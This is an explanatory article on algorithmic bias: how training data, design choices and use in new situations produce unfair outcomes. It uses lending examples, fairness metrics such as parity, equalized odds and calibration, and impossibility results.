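# Algorithmic bias: how training data, design and use in new situations produce unfair outcomes, with evidence from lending

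## What algorithmic bias is and where it comes from

Algorithmic bias is a systematic slant in a computer system's output that is unfair to some individuals or groups. People apply the term to software that ranks job applicants, recognizes faces, estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or decides who gets a loan. Lending is useful for studying algorithmic bias because lenders have scored applicants by formula for decades, they eventually learn who repaid, and the law forbids them to base decisions on protected characteristics such as race, sex or age.

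The definition comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which is still the usual starting point. A system discriminates when it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns someone an undesirable outcome. It discriminates unfairly when the grounds are "unreasonable or inappropriate", and it is biased only if it does this systematically. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, a workshop report from the same year by Friedman, Brok and colleagues, explains that this definition excludes systematic errors without unfair outcomes and unfair outcomes that occur only by chance.

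### Systematic and unfair

Friedman and Nissenbaum test the definition on an imaginary program that helps a credit company decide whom to accept. The program would be biased if it consistently gave poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, because a surname is not a proper reason to refuse credit. Giving poor ratings to people who consistently fail to pay their bills is just as systematic, and just as unwelcome to them, but it isn't bias, because a credit company has a good reason to avoid customers who don't pay.

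Suppose a random glitch corrupts one copy of an applicant's record, and the applicant happens to have an ethnic surname. The applicant's rating drops, and they lose out unfairly. But the program is unreliable rather than biased, because the glitch could have hit anybody, and if it happened again it would be no more likely to hit the same person or others of the same ethnicity.

Friedman and Nissenbaum's example of an error that is systematic but not unfair comes from the Gulf War. On February 25, 1991, a Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. The computer counted tenths of a second and converted the count with only 24 bits of precision,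 which produced an error that grew in proportion to how long the system had been on. The error was 0.0034 seconds after one hour. After 100 hours, roughly how long this battery had been running, it was 0.3433 seconds, enough to shift the area the radar searched by about 687 meters. Engineers had designed the Patriot to run for a few hours at a time against aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2, but the Army was running it for days against missiles that flew at Mach 5. The error was systematic and its consequences were terrible, but Friedman and Nissenbaum do not count it as bias because it did not single anyone out for unfair treatment.

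Most of the difficulty in defining algorithmic bias is in deciding what counts as "unfair". Grounds for a lending decision can be inappropriate even if they predict repayment. Suppose people with certain surnames had defaulted (failed to repay a loan as agreed) more often in the past, perhaps because lenders had charged them more. Their surnames would then help predict risk, but most people would still consider it unfair to use them. Even a ground that seems appropriate, such as a poor payment record, can reflect past unfairness, because a borrower who was charged an unjustly high interest rate is more likely to have missed payments. Statistics alone therefore can't determine what is unfair, although researchers have proposed many formal measures to make the judgment precise.

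The 1996 definition also does not quite fit some of the cases it was meant to cover. The workshop report opens with punch-card voting systems, whose complicated instructions led less educated voters to spoil their ballots more often. The machine has no information about anyone's education, so it can't be rejecting votes "on grounds" of it. The case counts as bias because of the unequal result. Later writers have moved the definition toward results. Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts inaccurate or otherwise disparate performance as algorithmic bias, alongside prejudicial and discriminatory outcomes, when it follows attributes such as race or gender. This broader definition makes bias easier to measure, because an auditor can count errors by group without first settling what the grounds were. Its drawback is that it includes some disparities that have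 a good justification, which the 1996 definition would not have called bias.

Statisticians use the same word for something else. An estimator $\hat{\theta}$ of some true value $\theta$ is biased, in their sense, if it is off on average:

$$\text{bias}(\hat{\theta}) = E[\hat{\theta}] - \theta$$

A model can have either kind of bias without the other. One that overstates every applicant's chance of default by two percentage points is statistically biased, but it treats all groups alike. Now suppose two equally large groups both default at a rate of 10%, and a model predicts 14% for one and 6% for the other. The average prediction is 10%, so a check of the overall average finds no statistical bias, even though members of the first group pay for a risk they don't pose. Danks and London (2017) argue in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that people use "bias" sometimes as a neutral description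 and sometimes as an accusation, which confuses debates about when anyone needs to respond.

### One application, step by step

Following a single loan application shows where bias can enter. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses an imaginary loan-approval system to describe the usual steps in machine learning. We can add an imaginary applicant, a dental assistant who earns $48,000, holds two credit cards, has a gap in her credit history and wants to borrow $10,000 for one year. The lender must underwrite the loan, which means deciding whether to grant it and at what price.

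Much of what happens to a loan applicant depends on decisions the lender made before she applied. The lender first collected training data, the past cases from which a model learns its rule. It had to decide whose cases to include, such as those of state residents, past loan applicants or people with credit cards. Whatever it chose, its own records show repayment only for people who got a loan.

The lender would like to know whether she is creditworthy, but no database has a column for that. Its staff therefore picked something they could record, such as default within a year. This is the target, the quantity the model predicts, and its recorded value in each past case is the label. A measured quantity that stands in for one that nobody can measure is a proxy. (The same word has a second use in this field, for a piece of information that reveals a protected characteristic without naming it,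 as a home address can reveal race.)

The features come next. These are the pieces of information about an applicant that the model uses as input, and Suresh and Guttag mention debt history, number of credit cards, income and occupation. To prepare these for the model, the lender's software might fill the gap in the dental assistant's credit history with an estimate, put her occupation into a broader category and rescale her income to a number between 0 and 1. The model therefore receives a somewhat simplified description of her.

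Training fits the model to the past. With 1,000 past cases, the lender might use 600 to train the model, 100 to choose between versions of it and 300 for a final test. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model so as to reduce a penalty for wrong predictions. A common penalty is the cross-entropy loss, which for one past loan is

$$-\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance of default and $y$ is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. A prediction of 10% costs about 0.11 if the borrower repaid and about 2.30 if the borrower defaulted. The algorithm minimizes the average over all the training cases, so a group with few past loans has little influence on the result.

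When the dental assistant applies, the model turns her features into a score, such as 0.12 for a 12% chance of default. The lender will want its scores to be calibrated, meaning that predicted default rates match observed ones. For example, about 12% of all applicants who score 0.12 should default.

A score decides nothing until someone sets a cutoff. If the lender earns $1,000 in interest on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on average when the borrower defaults, then lending is worthwhile (ignoring other costs) when

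$$(1-p)\times 1{,}000 > p \times 6{,}000$$

which works out to a risk below one in seven, or about 14.3%. She gets her loan, though not by much. A model that overstated her risk by three points would have refused her. Suresh and Guttag note that the two possible mistakes matter to different people. Applicants worry about refusals of people who would have repaid, and lenders worry more about loans to people who don't.

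The last step is setting the price, and many lenders charge riskier borrowers more. This lender needs about $818 in interest to break even on a borrower with a 12% risk, but about $383 at 6%. If the model had mistakenly doubled its estimate of her risk, she would be approved but pay more than twice the fair price, and a study that looked only at approvals would not detect the overcharge.

The law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, for example when a lender adds points to every woman's risk score. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The doctrine's place in US credit law is contested.

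### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum sort biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society, institutions or the individuals who shape a system, and usually exists before the system does. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers work around them, for example when they turn a matter of degree into a yes-or-no category. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, typically because the users, or what society knows and values, no longer match what the designers assumed.

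Friedman and Nissenbaum's best-known real case involves all three kinds of bias, if a hypothetical extension of it is included. In the 1980s, two computer systems, American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo, dominated flight booking by US travel agents. The software ranked the available flights, and agents made about 90% of their bookings from the first screen, according to a figure that Friedman and Nissenbaum cite. The ranking favored trips that stayed with one airline throughout, a seemingly harmless preference for convenience that helped the systems' owners and put foreign airlines at a disadvantage. Foreign airlines did not fly routes within the United States, so a traveler from an inland city who wanted to cross the Atlantic with one of them had to change carriers, and the trip dropped to a later screen.

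To the extent that the owners wanted this result, the bias was preexisting, because it came from a commercial interest that someone wrote into the software. The bias was also partly technical, because the small screen forced the system to show flights a few at a time, which made the ranking influential. To illustrate emergent bias, Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a system that originally covers only domestic airlines, where the preference for single-carrier trips puts nobody at a systematic and unfair disadvantage. If the system is extended to international airlines, the same preference does create such a disadvantage, even though the ranking rule hasn't changed.

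Today people more often list the sources of bias as training data, design choices, and use in situations the system was not built for. These match the older categories fairly well. Society's existing inequalities reach a modern lending model mainly through its training data, technical bias comes largely from design, and emergent bias comes from use. Official lists look similar. The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which covers several US agencies, named data and datasets, model opacity and access, and design and use. Opacity differs from the other sources because it makes a model harder to check but doesn't in itself make it unfair.

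The match is loosest for preexisting bias, because Friedman and Nissenbaum classify bias by where it originated, while the modern list classifies it by where it entered the system. Old prejudice can enter even a system with no training data, such as Sabre or Apollo, which ranked flights by rules that people had written. Friedman and Nissenbaum also describe a loan advisor that counts it against applicants if they live in an "undesirable" neighborhood, because the lender or the designer holds a stereotype about the people there. Here, preexisting bias enters through a design choice. Such bias can also be unintentional. The workshop report cites a 1987 experiment in which software designers unknowingly produced programs better suited to boys than to girls.

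The standard explanation for algorithmic bias is now that "the data is biased". Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, report a concern that machine learning research concentrates on preexisting bias and neglects technical and emergent bias. Birhane likewise objects to the slogan "bias in, bias out", which treats data as the only source of bias.

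### Sources by stage of development

Suresh and Guttag divide the subject more finely, into seven sources of harm at stages from data collection to deployment. The lending examples in the table are illustrations, and the last column relates each source to the shorter modern list.

| Source | What goes wrong | A possible case in lending | Shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reflect an unjust world | Employers underpaid a group for decades, and its recorded incomes are low | Training data |
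| Representation bias | The sample has too few of some people, or comes from another place or time | A lender uses a model of Boston borrowers in Indianapolis | Training data or use |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor proxy, or a worse one for some groups | Credit files omit rent that tenants paid on time | Training data or design |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same fact means different things | Frequent job changes are a warning sign in one trade and normal in another | Design |
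| Learning bias | The training method widens gaps in performance | Minimizing average error sacrifices accuracy for a small group | Design |
| Evaluation bias | The test data or the measure of success hides a problem | The lender checks only overall accuracy | Design |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its purpose | A landlord picks tenants by a loan-default score | Use |

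Historical bias can arise even when the sample is perfect and every number in it is correct, so better measurement alone cannot eliminate all algorithmic bias.

Suresh and Guttag's labels only partly match Friedman and Nissenbaum's older ones. Suresh and Guttag say that preexisting bias might correspond to their historical bias when it consists of stereotypes that datasets reflect, but they put the prejudices of people who label data under measurement bias. They also divide use in a new situation into two categories. They call it representation bias when the people a model scores differ from those in its training data, which is one form of distribution shift (a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on). They call it deployment bias when the problem a model is supposed to solve doesn't match what people do with it. Friedman and Nissenbaum would call both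 emergent. Danks and London have five categories, including "transfer context bias" for use in the wrong setting. None of these schemes is the single correct one, and the same case can have a different name in each.

Nor does each case belong in a single row. Suresh and Guttag say outright that their categories are not mutually exclusive, and some of the sources feed each other. Suppose recent immigrants make up 5% of a lender's applicants. Few of them appear among its past borrowers, and their credit files are thin because foreign records don't carry over. Training aims at the lowest average error, so the model fits everyone else first. Say it ends up misjudging 30% of immigrants and 8% of other applicants. The overall error rate is then

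$$0.05 \times 30\% + 0.95 \times 8\% = 9.1\%$$

which looks respectable, and a lender that checks only this number will put the model to work. Representation, measurement, learning and evaluation bias have all contributed, and it would be hard to say how much of the 30% belongs to each.

Trying to separate the sources of bias is still useful, because a remedy for one can fail against another. Suresh and Guttag give two hypothetical examples. In the first, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. In the second, a colleague's model for hiring lab technicians rates women as less suitable than men. He also adds data on more women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings that people gave past candidates, and the new records carry the same prejudice as the old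 ones. A lender with too few immigrants among its past borrowers is partly in the medical researcher's position. If the lender had instead trained its model to imitate the past decisions of prejudiced loan officers, adding more of those decisions would only teach the model the same prejudice.

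## When a pattern of errors is unfair

A critic who calls a lender's model biased needs some idea of what a fair model would do differently. Researchers have developed dozens of statistical measures of fairness. According to *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026), most of those used in credit scoring belong to three families, which compare groups' approval rates, their error rates, or the reliability of the predictions made about them. Each family reflects a different moral claim, and a lender usually can't satisfy all three at once.

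In a simple example, a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B. If it lent to everyone, 80 people in A and 50 in B would repay. Its model scores each applicant as having either a 90% or a 40% chance of repaying.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| A | 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| B | 90% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
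| B | 40% | 80 | 32 | 48 |

The lender approves everyone with the high score and nobody with the low one. At the earlier figures of $1,000 earned on each repaid loan and $6,000 lost on each default, it makes an average of $300 per high scorer and would lose an average of $3,200 per low scorer.

### Approval rates

Write $D=1$ if the lender approves an applicant and $G$ for the applicant's group. Equal approval rates, which researchers also call demographic or statistical parity, require that

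$$P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B)$$

The lender approves 80% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B. The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's, so here it is 20/80, or 0.25. Under a common rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

The rule comes from hiring. Four US federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules in July 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency that enforces employment discrimination law has sent the White House a plan to rescind them. The ratio itself is only arithmetic, and the law firm Ogletree describes adverse-impact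 analysis as a statistical method rather than a theory of discrimination. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ratio remains the most common way to judge algorithmic lenders, mainly because outsiders rarely see anything more detailed.

Equal approval rates rest on the moral claim that every group should receive credit in the same proportion. Someone might believe this because they think unfair treatment caused the groups' differences in creditworthiness, or because they think society works better when credit reaches everybody. But the measure doesn't depend on which applicants in each group get the loans. If the lender approved A's 80 high scorers and B's 80 low scorers, the adverse impact ratio would be a perfect 1.0, even though the lender would have turned away the 20 best applicants in B and lent to 48 people who would default.

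### Error rates

The second family looks at mistakes. Let $Y=1$ if an applicant would repay. Equal error rates require the groups to match on both of these:

$$P(D=0 \mid Y=1, G) \quad \text{(good borrowers denied)}$$
$$P(D=1 \mid Y=0, G) \quad \text{(defaulters approved)}$$

In the example, the lender wrongly denies 8 of A's 80 good borrowers (10%) and 32 of B's 50 (64%). It also lends to 8 of A's 20 defaulters (40%) but only 2 of B's 50 (4%). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the term "equalized odds" for the requirement that both error rates be the same across groups. A weaker version, "equal opportunity", requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

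On this view, people who would behave the same way deserve the same treatment. A good borrower in B has done nothing to deserve six times the risk of refusal that a good borrower in A faces. This is probably the most intuitive complaint about the lender. Atif and Giudici cite researchers who consider error rates especially relevant to credit because wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals have very different costs.

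Error rates are hard to measure in lending because a real lender has repayment records only for the people it approved. The rates also depend on the cutoff, as well as the model. If this lender approved everyone, it would deny no good borrowers and approve all the defaulters in both groups, so the groups' error rates would be equal even though no scores had changed.

### Calibration within groups

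The third requirement concerns the score $S$ itself. It is calibrated within groups if, for every score $s$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B) = s$$

The lender's model is calibrated for both groups. Among people with a 90% score, 72 of 80 in group A and 18 of 20 in group B repay, which is 90% in each group. The low score is equally accurate. A closely related measure, predictive parity, compares outcomes across groups only for people on one side of the cutoff. The model satisfies this too, because 10% of approved applicants and 60% of rejected applicants in each group would default.

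Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain that if a 90% score meant a 90% chance for group A but a 75% chance for group B, anyone using the scores would have an incentive to consider people's group as well, and to treat two people with the same score differently.

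Good borrowers in group B can correctly complain that the model misclassifies them far more often than good borrowers in the other group, even though the lender is right that a given score indicates the same risk in both groups.

### Why the measures conflict

This argument is older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces it to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that no test could meet them all. The argument returned in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants in US courts are to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk label. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that people labeled high-risk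 reoffended at similar rates in both groups.

Both were right about the numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this kind of conflict is nearly unavoidable. Their fairness conditions are calibration within groups and two "balance" conditions, which adapt equal error rates to scores. People who would repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who would default. In the example, good borrowers average 85% in A and 58% in B, and defaulters average 60% in A and 42% in B, so the model fails both balance conditions.

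The proof needs only school algebra. Suppose we want a different score that meets all three conditions, and let $g$ be the average score of good borrowers and $d$ that of defaulters, the same in each group. If the score is calibrated, the scores in a group must add up to the number of people in it who repay. For A and B, this gives

$$80g + 20d = 80$$
$$50g + 50d = 50$$

The second equation means that $d = 1-g$, and substituting this into the first gives $g=1$ and $d=0$. Every good borrower must then have a score of 100% and every defaulter a score of 0%, so the lender would have to predict perfectly.

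The only other exception is equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group would repay. The two equations are then identical and have many solutions. One is to give everybody the same score, which is fair by all three standards but doesn't help a lender choose borrowers. Equal base rates make it possible for a model to meet the conditions, but don't guarantee that it will.

The theorem assumes only that each person has a correct answer (would repay or wouldn't) and that the model is given some set of features. It applies even to a model that predicts exactly what share of people with each set of features would repay. It holds however the model was built and whether or not the model has access to the applicant's group, and it applies equally to a loan officer who estimates risk by hand.

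Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Applied to lending, her formula connects the share of good borrowers denied (FPR), the share of defaulters approved (FNR), the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted (PPV) and the group's default rate $p$:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

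The "positive" in these abbreviations is default, the bad outcome. PPV is 60% in both groups, so the middle term is 2/3 for each. The false positive rate is then $0.25 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.60 = 10\%$ for group A and $1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.96 = 64\%$ for group B. The first term depends only on the default rate, and it is four times as large for B. If the middle term is the same for both groups, their false positive rates or their last terms must therefore differ. The exceptions are equal default rates, perfect prediction, and the narrow case of a lender that rejects only people who would default. Such a lender has a middle term of zero and denies no good borrowers in either group.

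The COMPAS data covered 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping predictive parity, would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend. She suggests that giving up predictive parity may be better in some cases, for instance by using different cutoffs for different groups.

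Equal approval rates also conflict with the other requirements. The average calibrated score in a group equals its base rate, so calibrated scores can't have the same distribution in groups that repay at different rates. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, any two of the three requirements conflict if they must hold at every cutoff, excluding perfect scores and scores that predict nothing.

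They also prove that no finite checklist of such measures can certify a model as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, the groups will also differ on some measure that isn't on the list. This result is less worrying than it sounds, at least for lending, because the extra measure in the proof is a mathematical function of applicants' data, and there may be no moral reason to care about it.

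### Whether one measure should win

One reply to the impossibility results is that not all the conflicting fairness measures are worth satisfying. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a decision maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same cutoff to everyone. On this view, the resulting differences in error rates between groups are not a defect, because error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group.

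Corbett-Davies and Goel support this with a calculation from the Broward County data. They assume that the best policy would be to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. Equalizing false positive rates would then require a cutoff of 17% for one racial group and 31% for the other. Making the predictions worse can also equalize the rates. When they blended the scores of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants, the false positive rate for Black defendants fell, but it matched the white rate only once the scores were barely better than chance, so luck would largely determine who was detained.

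The lending example has the same problem. One way to equalize both error rates is to approve all 20 of B's high scorers and choose by lot 42 of A's 80 high scorers and 14 of B's 80 low scorers. The lender then approves about 47% of good borrowers and 21% of defaulters in each group. But it turns away 38 high scorers in A, and its expected profit of $30,000 becomes a loss of about $26,000. About 31% of its borrowers in B will default, compared with 10% in A. Equal opportunity costs the lender less, because it can be met by cutting A's approvals from 80 to 32 and leaving B's unchanged, but that doesn't seem to help anyone.

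Real credit data give a less extreme result. Hardt and colleagues studied 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, using a hypothetical lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cutoff for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% for equal opportunity, 80.2% for equalized odds and 69.8% for equal approval rates. Giving good borrowers of every race the same chance of a loan would therefore have cost the lender about 6.5% of the maximum profit, compared with using the single cutoff.

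Relying on calibration also has a serious problem, which Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves emphasize. A lender can throw away information and still have calibrated scores. If the lender in the example ignored everything it knew about individuals in B and gave each a score of 50%, the scores would still be calibrated, because half of the group would repay. But the lender would now reject the whole group, including 18 good borrowers it used to approve. Redlining, the illegal practice of refusing credit to whole neighborhoods, works in much the same way. The fairness of a common cutoff therefore depends on the effort that went into the risk estimates.

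I think much of the disagreement comes down to B's 32 rejected good borrowers.

On the lender's data, the good borrowers in B who were rejected look exactly like the 48 low scorers who would default, so a defender of the single cutoff can say that it treated them like everyone else with the same apparent risk. The rejected borrowers would answer that the lender recognized 90% of the good borrowers in A but only 36% of those in B, and that it should find better information. Better information would often help, but it wouldn't necessarily close the gap. In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel's predictions ranked Black defendants by risk slightly more accurately than white defendants, and the false positive rates still differed widely.

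The right measure may also depend on what happens after the prediction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for decisions to detain people, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads. Lending is hard to match to any of these cases because a wrongful refusal denies someone an opportunity, while a wrongful approval can leave someone with a debt they can't pay.

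### Where the base rates come from

The impossibility results take the groups' base rates as given. Critics reply that these rates may themselves reflect injustice, through measurement bias or historical bias.

Measurement bias makes the records wrong. Chouldechova warns that her data show who was caught reoffending, not who reoffended. In the national figures she cites, police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the groups' recorded reoffending rates will differ more than their true rates, which may even be equal. Calibration doesn't protect against this, because a score can be perfectly calibrated to distorted records.

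Historical bias leaves the records accurate. If B's members default more often because past discrimination left them with lower savings, then 50 of them really would default, and a lender that ignored this would lose money and leave many of them in financial trouble. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past social and economic discrimination contributes to such differences, but they think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for describing them accurately. They allow that a lender or government might set different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. Error rates can't determine whether to do this, because the choice depends on who should bear the burden of past injustice.

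### How large the conflict is in practice

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners would often accept a difference of a few percentage points instead of exact equality, and that this makes the conflict much milder. They counted the combinations of error rates and predictive values that are mathematically possible for two groups. With a tolerance of five points on each measure, they found many workable combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than about 20 points. They say base rate gaps of 10 to 15 points are common. The gap between A and B is 30 points, which is above the 20-point limit.

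This is consistent with the work of Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem. A score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem doesn't specify how close counts as "nearly", and Bell and colleagues find that ordinary tolerances leave a fair amount of room for a score to meet all three conditions approximately.

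They also tested five real datasets, including one of 30,000 customers of a Taiwanese lender, where 20.9% of women and 24.2% of men defaulted. For every list size they tried, they found a set of customers that approximately satisfied all the measures. They sometimes failed on other datasets. For results on a Ukrainian-language exam, they found no acceptable set when comparing the sexes, even though the base rates differed by only 6.4 percentage points. The outcome was rare in that dataset, and conflict between the measures is harder to avoid when base rates are far from 50%.

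An important weakness of these experiments is that the program choosing the sets had data on how everyone had turned out. The results therefore show that a suitable set of people exists, but not that a model could find it from the information on an application. Work by Rodolfa and colleagues, which Bell and colleagues cite, provides better evidence on that point. In four public policy problems, Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted models to miss people in need at similar rates across groups, with almost no loss of precision. But they equalized only one fairness measure, in programs with limited places, so a lender that wants to equalize several measures at once can't assume that the loss will be as small.

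### Why unequal rates don't prove bias

Approval and default rates are the figures outsiders can get most easily, and both can mislead. Suppose a lender estimates every applicant's risk perfectly and approves anyone with less than a 10% risk of default, whatever their group. It has 100 applicants from each of two new groups, C and D.

| Risk of default | Applicants in C | Applicants in D | Decision |
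|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 10 | Approve |
| 9% | 20 | 40 | Approve |
| 15% | 20 | 50 | Deny |

The lender holds everyone to the same standard, but it approves 80% of C and 50% of D. The adverse impact ratio is therefore 0.625, which fails the four-fifths rule. Among the people it approves, 3.75% default in C and 7.6% in D. Because the standard is the same, it would be wrong to infer bias against D from the approval rates, or too much leniency toward D from the default rates.

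Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Testing whether a lender applied the same standard means looking at people at the margin, close to the cutoff. An average default rate also includes people well inside the cutoff, and C has more very safe borrowers. Coots and colleagues make the same point with a 10% cutoff. A group's default rate is the average risk of all its members below the cutoff, so it will generally differ between groups even if the lender does nothing wrong.

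Equal default rates can mislead too. Suppose the lender started rejecting 37 of the 40 applicants in D with a 9% risk, while still approving every applicant in C with the same risk. The default rate among its borrowers in D would fall to about 3.6%, almost the same as in C, so the lender would look fair even though it had begun to discriminate.

Rates also change with who applies. If 50 more people from group B applied, all with the high score, and 45 of them would repay, B's approval rate would rise from 20% to about 47%. The share of its good borrowers whom the lender denies would fall from 64% to about 34%. An advertising campaign aimed at safe borrowers could cause this change, even though the lender would treat every original applicant the same as before.

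A better test compares people at the cutoff. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022), drawing on work by the legal scholar Ian Ayres, gives the condition for a cutoff $t$ as

$$E(Y \mid G=g_1, S=t) = E(Y \mid G=g_2, S=t)$$

which means that borrowers who only just qualified should repay equally often in every group. If marginal borrowers in D repaid more often than marginal borrowers in C, the lender would in effect be holding D to a stricter standard. The test needs enough borrowers near the cutoff to give a reliable answer, and it still can't detect a lender that has neglected to collect useful information about one group. Where lenders charge each borrower a different rate, auditors can compare profits instead, as Coots and colleagues did for a US online lending platform, on the reasoning that accurately priced loans should earn similar returns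 from every group.

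## Bias from training data

A model trained on past loans can learn the wrong rule for four reasons. The labels may record what a loan officer decided, not whether the borrower repaid. A group may have too few past borrowers for the model to learn much about it. The credit files of people in a group may contain little information. Lenders don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

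### Labels that record past decisions

Some training labels record undisputed facts, such as whether a borrower repaid. Others record human decisions and may contain human bias, as *Getting Fairness Right* (2020) points out. The choice between them is a design decision. A lender that wants to automate its loan officers' work has practical reasons to train a model on their decisions, because it has one for every past application, including those it refused, and doesn't have to wait to see who defaults. But the model is then trained to treat any prejudice in those decisions as correct.

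Suppose loan officers approved 90 of 100 applicants in one group and 70 of 100 equally creditworthy applicants in another. Training penalizes a model for departing from those decisions, so if its features distinguish the groups, even indirectly, it will do best by giving the second group a lower chance of approval. Testing won't expose the problem, because the test labels are also officers' decisions, and a model that treated the two groups equally would look less accurate than one that reproduced the disparity.

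Blum and Stangl's *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) describes this situation with a simple formal model, in which a biased process changes each deserved positive label in one group to a negative with probability $v$. If a share $q$ of the group deserves approval, the recorded approval rate is

$$(1-v)\,q$$

In the example, $q$ is 90% and $v$ is 20/90, or about 22%, which gives the recorded 70%. The gap doesn't depend on the number of cases.

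In *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, Tenev (2024) tested the mechanism on 2,067,993 real applications for 30-year US home-purchase mortgages. Nobody knows exactly how much prejudice the original decisions contained, so Tenev added a known amount by randomly changing approvals of Hispanic or Latino applicants to denials until their denial rate doubled from 9.5% to about 19%. Tenev then trained a model on the altered decisions without using ethnicity as an input. With a cutoff chosen to keep the overall denial rate at about 7.2%, the model denied 17.3% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 6.4% of everyone else.

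Because the added denials were random, the model couldn't learn which individuals would receive one. It could only learn that details common among Hispanic applicants, such as their county, were associated with denial. In a second version, Tenev directed the added denials at the neighborhoods with the highest share of Hispanic residents, as a prejudiced lender might. The model again reproduced much of the bias, even though it was given each applicant's county but not their neighborhood.

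The simulated prejudice was severe, turning roughly one in nine approvals of Hispanic applicants into denials. The experiment shows that ordinary mortgage data contain enough information for a model to copy prejudice of this size, but not how much prejudice real lenders' decisions contain.

### Too few borrowers from a group

Accurate labels don't help much if they mostly describe other people. Suppose that heavy debts mean a 30% risk of default for most applicants, but only a 10% risk for members of one small group, who tend to have steadier jobs that the data don't record. The group makes up 5% of heavily indebted borrowers. A model that can't distinguish the groups will estimate everyone's risk at

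$$0.95 \times 30\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 29\%$$

With the earlier cutoff of 14.3%, the lender will refuse members of the small group who would have been good customers. Collecting more data won't change this as long as the group's share stays at 5%.

Something like this may happen with mortgages. In Tenev's original data, lenders denied Hispanic or Latino applicants more often overall. But among applicants whose debt payments exceeded 80% of their income, lenders denied 75% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 80% of others. A rule fitted mainly to the majority would miss that reversal. Lenders may have denied the Hispanic or Latino applicants in this group less often because they had other strengths that lenders could see but the public data omit.

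A separate model for the small group would avoid the averaging, but the law restricts the use of protected characteristics, and the model would have very few cases to learn from. If the group has 20 past borrowers with a true default risk of 10%, the chance that at least three of them defaulted is about one in three. The lender would then estimate the risk at 15% or more and refuse the whole group. With 2,000 past borrowers, a default rate that high would be extremely unlikely.

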